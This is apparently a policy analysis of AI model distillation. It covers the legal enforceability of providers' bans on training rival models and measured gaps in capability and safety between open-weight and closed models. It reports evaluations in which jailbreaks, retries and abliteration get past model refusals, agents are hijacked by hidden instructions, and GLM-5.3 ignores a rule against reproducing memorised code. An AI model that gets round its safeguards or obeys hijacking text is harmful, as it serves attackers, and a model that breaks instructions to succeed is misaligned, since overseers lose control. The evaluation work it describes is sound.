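An open-weight developer gives up little by permitting distillation, since it can't see what people do with the weights anyway. Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly upload copies of open models with the license changed or missing. They also doubt that anyone holds copyright in model weights, and an open license works by granting permission to use something copyrighted. If they are right, users of R1 may not have needed DeepSeek's permission, and Google may have had no power to attach conditions to models distilled from Gemma. Clear permission is still useful to a developer whose lawyers want legal certainty.

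### Who has to obey the contract?

American courts readily accept online contracts. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, enforces a contract if the user clicked to agree to it, but not if the terms merely appear somewhere on the site. Notices beside a sign-in button fall in between. Anthropic requires people to accept its terms before they can create a Claude account, so it should have little trouble showing that the account holder agreed.

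However, the account holder may not be the company that trained the model. A contract binds only those who made it. If a reseller saves Claude's answers and sells them to a developer, the reseller has broken its contract with Anthropic, but the developer never had one. A developer who finds the answers on a public web page has no contract either. The blogger Eric Hartford concludes in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that customers can publish their output under an open license and OpenAI's restrictions won't apply to others who use it.

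The contract would also bind the developer if Anthropic could show that the reseller was acting as the developer's agent. That is more plausible for a reseller the developer set up through a shell company, as Anthropic says MiniMax did, than for one that sells transcripts to anyone. If that argument fails, Anthropic can sue the reseller, but a small company running thousands of false accounts is unlikely to have much money and can easily disappear.

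Anthropic could also sue the buyer for knowingly encouraging the reseller to break its contract. X Corp., which owns the social network X, made this kind of claim when it sued Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts. A federal judge rejected it in 2024, for reasons that could also defeat the contract claim.

### How much could a provider recover?

Even if a customer plainly broke the contract, the provider has to prove its loss. It would need to estimate how many sales it lost because the teacher's text made the student better. Nobody has published a good way to measure that, as is clear from the disagreement over how much of a student's performance comes from distillation.

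Anthropic's contract limits what each side can owe the other to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes lost profits altogether. If a developer paid Anthropic $2 million in a year and trained a model that took $100 million of business from Anthropic, Anthropic could recover at most $2 million for breach of contract.

OpenAI drafted its business contract more carefully. A customer who breaks the rule against developing competing models can owe OpenAI for lost profits, and the 12-month limit doesn't apply to willful misconduct.

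Anthropic's limit on damages applies only as far as the law permits. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that companies can't agree in advance to limit damages for willful injury, though they can for a pure breach of contract. Anthropic might therefore recover more by proving that a distiller committed fraud than that it broke the ban on training.

Both contracts send claims for money to private arbitration but let the provider ask a court for an injunction. An order to stop querying Claude would be useful, but one to stop distributing an open-weight student model would come too late if thousands of people had already downloaded it. A court in San Francisco also has little power over a company in Hangzhou.

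### Copyright in text nobody wrote

Copyright would avoid several of these problems because it applies to everyone, not just customers. But American copyright law requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture whose applicant had listed a machine as its only author. Two months earlier, the U.S. Copyright Office had concluded that writing prompts doesn't generally make someone the author of the result. So when a provider transfers its rights in an answer to a customer, it probably has no copyright to transfer.

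Users may have a better copyright claim than the providers, since they wrote their own prompts. If a reseller sold conversations containing a customer's essay or program, the customer could have a copyright case against whoever copied it.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025) shows what providers are missing. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of points of law. Thomson Reuters refused to license its content to Ross, a startup building a rival search tool, so Ross bought training material that another company had made using Westlaw. A federal judge ruled that Ross had infringed copyright and rejected its defense of fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, and Ross appealed.

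Ross was in much the same position as a developer who buys Claude transcripts. The middleman had broken Westlaw's terms, but Ross had no contract with Westlaw. Copyright law still applied to Ross's use of Westlaw's summaries because people had written them. Anthropic can't make the same argument about Claude's answers because they have no human author.

The law against breaking digital locks doesn't help much either. The relevant part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects copyrighted works, and a reasoning trace written by a model probably isn't one. The law therefore probably doesn't cover a distiller who breaks the encryption that providers now put on these traces.

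### When copyright law overrides a contract

Henderson and Lemley's main argument is that copyright law may also defeat the contract claim. The US Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state law that creates rights equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Congress left some things free for everyone to copy, such as facts and ideas, and companies could undo that choice if they could forbid copying by contract. Preemption can therefore apply to material that copyright doesn't protect, including AI output.

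Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract claim. Most ask whether the claim requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago held that a simple contract between two parties passes this test because it binds only those who agreed to it. The contract there came inside a software box and banned commercial use of a phone directory. Many courts have followed the decision.

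The federal appeals court in New York took the opposite view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that it was using a contract to claim a copyright owner's control over copying. Henderson and Lemley see almost exactly the same situation in distillation, where a company that doesn't own the text tries to control what people make from it.

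A federal trial court in California decided the case between X and Bright Data in 2024. Judge William Alsup asked the broader question of whether X's claims obstructed the purposes of copyright law. He found that they did, because X would exclude people from posts it didn't own, deprive them of fair use, and take control of material that Congress had left free.

Henderson and Lemley think all three objections apply to a ban on training competing models. The provider tells customers they own the output but restricts how they use it. It also trained its own model on other people's writing and defended that as fair use. Judge Alsup himself accepted part of that defense in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), ruling that training Claude on purchased books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated ones was not.

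When the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for collecting posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, Anthropic moved the case to federal court on the ground that copyright law preempted the claims. If Anthropic later asked a court to enforce its own terms against a distiller, it would have to explain why copyright law didn't preempt that claim too.

### What providers could answer

Judge Alsup's reasoning may not extend to a business contract. He was considering standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users, which he distinguished from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. A developer buying millions of exchanges is closer to the second case, especially if it signed an individual agreement. If it clicked through the standard terms under a false name, it falls between the two. His decision also doesn't bind other judges, even in the same court.

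Providers can argue that they are selling a service and that their rule limits the purposes it may be used for. Anthropic's wording suits this argument better than OpenAI's because it forbids accessing Claude for a certain purpose and doesn't mention copying. A court that follows *ProCD* would probably accept this argument, but one that follows the *Genius* decision might reply that training on Claude's answers means copying them, however the clause describes it.

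A provider could also make a more technical argument. The preemption rule covers "works of authorship", so if Claude's answers have no human author, they may fall outside the rule, leaving states free to enforce contracts about them. Henderson and Lemley would disagree, since they think the rule applies as long as the output is the kind of thing copyright covers, such as text or code. One appeals court did hold in 2004 that copyright law doesn't preempt claims over ideas because it doesn't cover ideas, but they think that decision was a mistake.

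Contract claims over scraping have also succeeded. LinkedIn lost a well-known ruling on computer fraud to hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn members' public profiles. But in November 2022, a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and by having contractors use fake accounts. The companies then settled, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop scraping. That sum is small for Alibaba, but the case shows that a California court will enforce such an agreement against a business that used false accounts, at least if the claim isn't preempted.

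Henderson and Lemley are right that the ban is much weaker than it looks, but "largely unenforceable" is too strong for the worst cases. The contract is nearly useless against a student model's developer who bought transcripts or found answers online. If a company opened accounts itself and agreed to the terms, the outcome depends on which line of cases the court follows, and the Ninth Circuit hasn't clearly chosen one.

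### Trade secrets and false accounts

Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Claude's ordinary answers don't fit this description well, since Anthropic sends them to anyone who pays. The law also expressly allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. Henderson and Lemley say it's unclear whether distillation counts as reverse engineering, because a student model can imitate a teacher model without revealing how the teacher works.

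Providers try to close this gap by contract. OpenAI bans reverse engineering, which it defines to include "model extraction or stealing attacks". Henderson and Lemley cite the law professor Camilla Hrdy, who argues from the trade secret statutes in *Keeping ChatGPT a Trade Secret While Selling It Too* (2025) that courts shouldn't enforce such clauses. The right to reverse engineer is one of the main limits on trade secrets, and it would mean little if every seller could remove it by contract.

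The strongest trade secret claim concerns hidden reasoning traces. Providers keep these secret by summarizing and encrypting them, and federal law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. A company that used false identities to extract raw traces could therefore have trouble defending this as reverse engineering. Unlike a contract claim, a trade secret claim can also be brought against a buyer who knew, or had reason to know, how the seller got the traces.

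*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) gives some support for protecting even ordinary answers when they are collected in bulk. The defendant had used a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court in Atlanta held that taking so many could still be improper. A provider could make the same argument about 151 million exchanges, though a California court wouldn't have to agree.

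The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, was once often used against people who broke a website's terms. The Supreme Court largely ended this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that someone who is allowed to use a computer system doesn't violate the Act just by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers therefore probably doesn't violate it.

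A company that returns under false names after Anthropic has banned it is in a weaker legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a business broke the law by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. *Van Buren* later left open whether a written rule is enough to close off access or whether a technical barrier is required. Anthropic's strongest case would be against a developer it had ordered by name to stay away, then blocked, and then caught using new accounts. Because that claim would depend on how the developer got in, it would avoid most of the argument about who owns the text, and it wouldn't matter whether the developer trained a competing model.

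### Can a company forbid its customers to compete?

A company can generally choose its customers, and courts have rejected antitrust claims from firms that wanted access to a rival's data. Selling only to customers who promise not to compete is more suspect. Henderson and Lemley point to a 2024 decision that allowed an antitrust case against LinkedIn to continue. The plaintiffs said LinkedIn gave better data access to companies that agreed not to compete with it. In an older case, a software company lost its copyright claim because its license barred customers from developing rival software for 99 years.

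An antitrust challenge to OpenAI or Anthropic would usually have to show that the company has enough market power for its ban on distillation to harm competition. That is difficult while several companies sell similar models, though it might be easier if nearly all of them impose the same ban. California law voids contracts that stop people from carrying on a lawful business, but the state's Supreme Court decided in 2020 that such contracts between businesses are invalid only if they harm competition more than they help it. A provider could therefore defend its ban as necessary to recover the cost of building the model.

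American officials have mostly worried that breaking a ban on distillation, rather than imposing one, harms competition. In February 2025, Melissa Holyoak, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, said DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on OpenAI's output in violation of OpenAI's policies.

### The effect on researchers and small developers

People who take contracts seriously may change their plans even if no court would enforce the ban. When Stanford researchers released Alpaca in 2023, they allowed only academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models. Other developers ignored the terms. Henderson and Lemley describe many datasets made from GPT's answers, including one for GPT4All. The ban therefore deters universities and companies with cautious lawyers more than the developers it was meant to stop.

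The terms treat safety data like any other model output. A small company whose new chatbot lost some of its refusals during training could restore them by training it on an OpenAI model's refusals, filtered as Zhang and colleagues filtered o1-mini's. But if the chatbot competes with OpenAI's, the contract forbids this, just as it forbids copying the programming skill of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's exception would let the company train a private filter for dangerous requests, but wouldn't cover sharing that filter with other developers.

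OpenAI's *Education Terms* contain the same ban, so university users aren't exempt. A researcher can argue that a model built for an experiment doesn't compete with anyone, and will often be right. The argument gets weaker if they publish the weights so that others can check the results. Anthropic can approve individual projects, which helps researchers who know whom to contact and can wait for an answer.

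Terms of service have discouraged other safety research too. Henderson and Lemley report that OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to make o1 reveal its reasoning. The image company Midjourney told users it would "come find You and collect that money" if they infringed someone's copyright and it cost the company money, while researchers were investigating whether image models copied protected work. Midjourney removed the threat after the researchers complained. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes penalizing companies that accumulate unenforceable terms, which would give providers a reason to drop bans they don't expect to be able to enforce in court.

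### Why haven't providers sued?

When Henderson and Lemley published their article in early 2025, they knew of no AI company that had sued to enforce such terms, although there were obvious targets. The responses Anthropic and OpenAI have described since then are bans, technical defenses, and reports to other companies and the government.

Henderson and Lemley think the legal weakness of the terms is a good explanation. They add that AI companies would make unsympathetic plaintiffs, having collected much of the web themselves. If the companies lost because copyright law overrides bans on training, the ruling would help every future distiller, and even winning on that question could help the websites whose terms they have ignored. Google may have made the same calculation about YouTube. It hasn't gone to court over the site's videos, even though AI companies are widely reported to have collected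 them.

Providers also have reasons not to sue that are unrelated to the strength of their claims. Most of the accused companies are in China, where an American judgment is hard to collect. A lawsuit would also force Anthropic to hand over records that show how it recognizes distillers, and would let the accused companies dispute its claims about who did the distilling. Claims for money would normally go to private arbitration, so a provider could have won or settled one without the public knowing. The lack of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that the terms are unenforceable, though it suggests that providers don't expect much from enforcing them.

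The contract is more useful to a provider outside court. Anthropic reserves the right to suspend any customer it reasonably believes is breaking the ban, and accepts no liability for any resulting losses. It can act within minutes, without proving anything to a judge. The terms are therefore a fairly good basis for closing accounts, but closing an account doesn't remove text the distiller has already saved, and a customer whom Anthropic wrongly suspects has little legal protection.

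## Does distillation widen the gap between capability and safety?

Terms of service rarely stop distillation, so developers behind the frontier can keep learning from the models ahead of them. This becomes dangerous if they catch up on abilities such as hacking sooner than they catch up on preventing misuse. The size of the danger depends on two delays. The capability lag is the time a follower takes to match an ability of the leader's model. The safety lag is the time the follower takes to match the leader's safeguards for that ability. The difference between them is the exposure window:

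exposure window = safety lag − capability lag

During this window, people can get the ability from the follower's model without the safeguards that come with the leader's.

Suppose a leading model learns to break into company networks. Without distillation, a follower would match the ability after nine months and the safeguards after twelve, leaving a three-month window in which it has the ability without the safeguards. If distillation lets the follower match the ability after five months but the safeguards still take twelve, the window grows to seven months, even though the safeguards are no worse than they would have been. Defenders also have four fewer months to fix their software before the window opens. If distillation brought the safeguards forward by four months too, the window would still open sooner but would last only three months.

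This arithmetic holds only if the follower can eventually match the leader's safeguards. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't make the people who run the model use system-level safeguards. Adding better safeguards to the next version doesn't fix this, since people keep their copies of the old one. The window may therefore never close for an open-weight model with a dangerous ability.

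### Measuring the capability lag

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared models using Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. They found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had been an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months.

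These averages are more reliable than any comparison of two models. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 (confidence interval 148.4 to 159.3), and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scores 158.2 (155.4 to 165.8). The two intervals overlap.

*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, finds longer lags. The analysts set score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model at each threshold. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them 4.3 months later. Recent lags were about twice as long on benchmarks with private questions as on those with public ones.

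The likely reason is that developers train on public questions, deliberately or not, so their models do better on those questions than on new problems. The analysts suspect that the lag on real work is even longer. But private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies sometimes run the models imperfectly. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks.

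The same pattern appears in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that Zhipu released in June. On GPQA, the public science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

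CAISI combines its results using item response theory, which jointly estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is. A gain of 400 points on its scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance. CAISI then looks for an American model of similar ability and compares release dates. It put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. Its April test put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

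Hacking has had the most attention because several governments test for it. Britain's AI Security Institute uses short tasks that each need one skill, and long simulated attacks on whole networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag of leading open-weight models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch index of hacking benchmarks and covers Zhipu's newer model, GLM-5.3.

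| Open-weight model | Measured by | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best since January 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General index | 4 months on average |
| Best available | *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Best available | *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI (2026) | General capability | about 8 months |
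| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General capability | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attacks | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking index | 6–7 months |

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, measured models by the length of the hacking tasks they can complete, based on how long a person would need. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were about 5.7 months behind, so the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

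Attackers may accept a weaker model if it is cheap. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 and well below the leading American models, but doesn't express the gap in months. One test was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own July report had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so a difference of two or three points means little.

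The gap was widest at the most serious level, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that level on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 reached it on none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it.

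Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Zhipu delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI's assessment, which NIST published on September 17, found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as quoted in Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) ("Chinese open AI GLM-5.3 has over twice its predecessor's attack-code ability").

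Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compare GLM-5.3 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected defenders in April because it could build complete attacks on its own. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that the two models' results were close. That implies a lag of about four months, shorter than Barry's estimate of six or seven. Both results could be right, because building exploits is only one part of hacking and Zhipu may have caught up fastest in that part. Anthropic also has an interest in presenting a rival's open model as dangerous.

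Lags like these give the age of the closed models that open ones have now matched, but they don't show how long today's closed models will stay ahead. AISI cautioned that GLM-5.2's results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. If Anthropic's tests are right, GLM-5.3 came close to repeating it in exploit development within months.

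### Comparing the safeguards

None of these evaluations measures the safety lag in months. That would require running the same attacks on leading models from different dates and finding the one whose safeguards matched the follower's. Evaluators have instead compared current models with each other. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has the broadest set of tests under one protocol.

GLM-5.2's best result was against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the agent reads. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that kept inventing new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open models, but fewer than the closed American models. This harder test covered only one malicious task.

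Whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with hacking depended on how openly CAISI stated the purpose. It refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious aim, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious aim. A developer who tested only the 30 requests would have thought the model much safer than it was.

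GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether it complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so some might have been useless to an attacker.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so any filters around Zhipu's own service played no part. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with their system-level safeguards on. This is a fair comparison of what a person can misuse, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models' training, which is the only part distillation can affect. To separate the effect of training from that of the safeguards, CAISI would have to repeat the safety tests with the American models' safeguards off, as they were in its capability tests.

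Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but retrying a few times got past the refusals.

Tests of GLM-5.3 had similar results. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude when Claude's safeguards were on. Anthropic chose the techniques and makes Claude, so this result needs independent confirmation.

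Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 attempted all 13 of the security company Irregular's attack scenarios without refusing and completed three at least once. In a separate test, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. A test of refusals would miss this failure to follow instructions. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too, so the results don't show whether GLM-5.3 is unusually prone to it.

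Safeguards on Chinese models have improved in at least one area, resistance to hijacking. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in security and performance, and that agents built on them were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions. GLM-5.2 appears much more resistant to hijacking, although it comes from another company and CAISI tested it with different attacks. The safety lag may therefore be shrinking for hijacking but still be long for help with exploits, so a single figure for it would be misleading.

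Developers also differ in what they publish. CAISI noted that Zhipu had reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, agent security or safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, grades companies on their safety practices and disclosures. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Zhipu and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. The American companies xAI and Meta also got a D. These grades depend heavily on policies and published documents, so a company could raise its grade without making its model harder to misuse.

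### How much of this does distillation cause?

Zhipu and Anthropic differ in their chips, staff, safety spending and whether they distill a rival's models. They also differ in whether they publish weights. CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place, and warned that people can remove them from any open-weight model. One method, abliteration, suppresses the model's refusal direction, and works whether the model learned to refuse from Claude, human examples or both. For someone willing to remove the refusals, whether the weights are released matters more than where the training data came from.

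The safety grades also don't correlate closely with the distillation accusations. xAI and Meta, which neither Anthropic nor the American agencies accused, scored no better than Zhipu and DeepSeek, so weak safety practices evidently have other causes.

GLM-5.3 is the most informative case on capability because it seems to rule out one alternative explanation, a bigger pretraining run. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the model uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2. Zhipu credits all its gains to more reinforcement learning and to synthetic training environments.

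Distillation could still have contributed, since a closed model can write reinforcement learning environments and grade the student's work in them. The Zhipu exchanges that Anthropic counted came shortly before the announcement, and Anthropic says Zhipu was seeking cyber skills. But reinforcement learning can also improve a model without help from a closed teacher, so the timing fits both explanations.

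Kimi K3 has prompted the opposite argument. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did poorly at developing exploits. This is plausible, since a distiller can't learn much about exploits from a teacher model whose filters block the subject. But Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less on hacking. Zhipu has also been accused of distillation, and its model did far better on the same kind of task a month later. If distillation can explain both results, neither is much evidence of its effect.

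Trends over time are no clearer. The LessWrong analysis found that the general lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since, while AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank. Distillation might have helped more with hacking than with other skills, or developers might have focused on it.

Even so, the evidence is stronger for the capability half of the formula than for the safety half. Training on a better model's answers usually improves a student, so distillation almost certainly shortens the capability lag. It could shorten or lengthen the safety lag, since students in controlled experiments sometimes refused more after learning only skills and sometimes less. If those effects roughly cancel out, distillation widens the window by about as much as it shortens the capability lag. It is reasonable to expect this widening, but nobody has measured how large it is.

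### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could measure it by starting from one pretrained model and training four copies. Two would learn from a closed model's outputs and two from other data, and one copy in each pair would also get a fixed amount of safety training. All four would use the same computing power. Here are some invented results:

| | Without closed-model output | With closed-model output |
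|---|---|---|
| No safety training | Capability 140, unsafe answers 40% | Capability 146, unsafe answers 50% |
| Safety training | Capability 139, unsafe answers 8% | Capability 145, unsafe answers 12% |

In this example, distillation adds 6 points of capability. Epoch's estimate of 8 points for four months is 2 points a month, so distillation would shorten the capability lag by three months. Distillation also raises the share of unsafe answers from 8% to 12% among the models with safety training. If leading models had taken two months to improve from 12% to 8%, the safety lag would grow by two months. The exposure window would then grow by five months.

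The table would also show whether safety training repairs the damage. In this example, it repairs most of the damage, reducing the difference in unsafe answers from 10 points to 4. If a real experiment gave this result, spending on safety would affect the finished model's behavior more than distillation would.

A fifth copy, trained on an open-weight teacher's outputs, would show whether the effect depends on the teacher being closed. The researchers should test every copy without filters, then test it again after trying to remove its refusals. They should also repeat the training with several base models and random seeds, because the results of the earlier experiments on refusals varied so much between students.

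Such a study would isolate the effect of the training data but wouldn't show how companies respond to it. A developer that saves money by distilling could spend it on safety or on releasing its next model sooner, and studying the four copies wouldn't reveal which.

Anthropic's new defenses may provide a rough test of distillation's effect on real companies. If the defenses work and distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, their next models should fall further behind. But the developers may have saved enough of Claude's output to last for some time, and they can turn to other providers. The lag could also grow because the leaders sped up, so a longer lag would be weak evidence that distillation had mattered. If the lag hasn't changed after a year of effective defenses, it will be hard to argue that distillation was the main reason Chinese developers kept up.

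## Does competition spread safety practices or weaken them?

Developers behind the leaders can narrow the gap in safety without distillation, because the leaders publish much of what they do about risk, and employees who change jobs take some of the unpublished knowledge with them. But a leader with rivals close behind has less time to be careful, so competition could also lower the leader's standards.

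### How practices reach a rival

Written policies are the best-documented way safety practices spread between competitors. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangerous abilities a model might gain and the safeguards Anthropic would need before going further. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) counts 11 other companies that have done so. It adds that the frameworks became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU, which can apply to companies that would never have adopted a framework voluntarily.

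Rivals can also train on published material. Anthropic, for example, publishes a constitution that describes how it wants Claude to behave. A rival could have its own model write answers that follow the constitution and then train on them, without using any text from Claude. Developers can also download safety datasets, classifiers and whole models. Shang and colleagues' best teacher, SafeLM, was an open model whose makers had built safety into its pretraining. A downloaded classifier gives a developer a system-level safeguard, which distillation can't provide.

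Hiring helps spread safety practices partly because documents leave out a lot of practical knowledge. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes how Anthropic made Claude resist jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons. Staff had to build classifiers into the production systems, keep them cheap to run, decide which customers to exempt, and get partner platforms to run the same checks. Someone who had done this work could help a new employer avoid many mistakes.

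Customers give developers reasons both to weaken safety practices and to strengthen them. They complain when a classifier blocks legitimate work, which gives a developer a reason to loosen it. They have a strong interest in protection against agent hijacking, because they would be the victims, but less interest in paying for refusals that protect other people. That could be why GLM-5.2's best safety result was on hijacking, though CAISI's tests don't measure Zhipu's motives.

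### Chinese frameworks on paper and in practice

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed a separate set of international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them. Compliance among companies elsewhere was also uneven. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates the third version of Anthropic's policy, lists twelve developers with published policies, none of them Chinese.

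DeepSeek has since published one. Its policy of December 3, 2026 refers to red lines from a framework by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This is a documented case of a safety practice reaching a developer through a public document. The Shanghai laboratory also applies the framework in its own risk assessments, such as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

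*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy; open release of its strongest models faces stricter review"; Liu, 2026) describes a policy under which DeepSeek sorts each new model into one of three tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model belongs in L1 if it is weaker than the best open-weight model, in L2 if it matches or beats that model, and in L3 if it matches the best models available only through controlled services. An internal ethics committee must approve the release of weights at L2 or above. DeepSeek tests these models without its service's filters, because the filters don't come with the weights.

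The tiers depend on what rivals have released. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that would be L2 for hacking. If Zhipu publishes a stronger one first, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is no less dangerous. The reasoning is that a weaker model adds little risk once a stronger one is public. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least cautious one would set the standard for all of them.

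Having a framework is also weak evidence of how a company's models behave. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the two separately, using evidence collected up to June 3, before DeepSeek's policy. Its grade for current harms covers safety benchmarks, along with privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use.

| Company | Published framework | Grade for frameworks | Grade for current harms |
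|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Zhipu | No | D− | C− |
| Alibaba | No | D− | C− |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D− |

Zhipu and Alibaba had no published framework but did better on current harms than Meta and xAI, which each had one. The reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a release decision.

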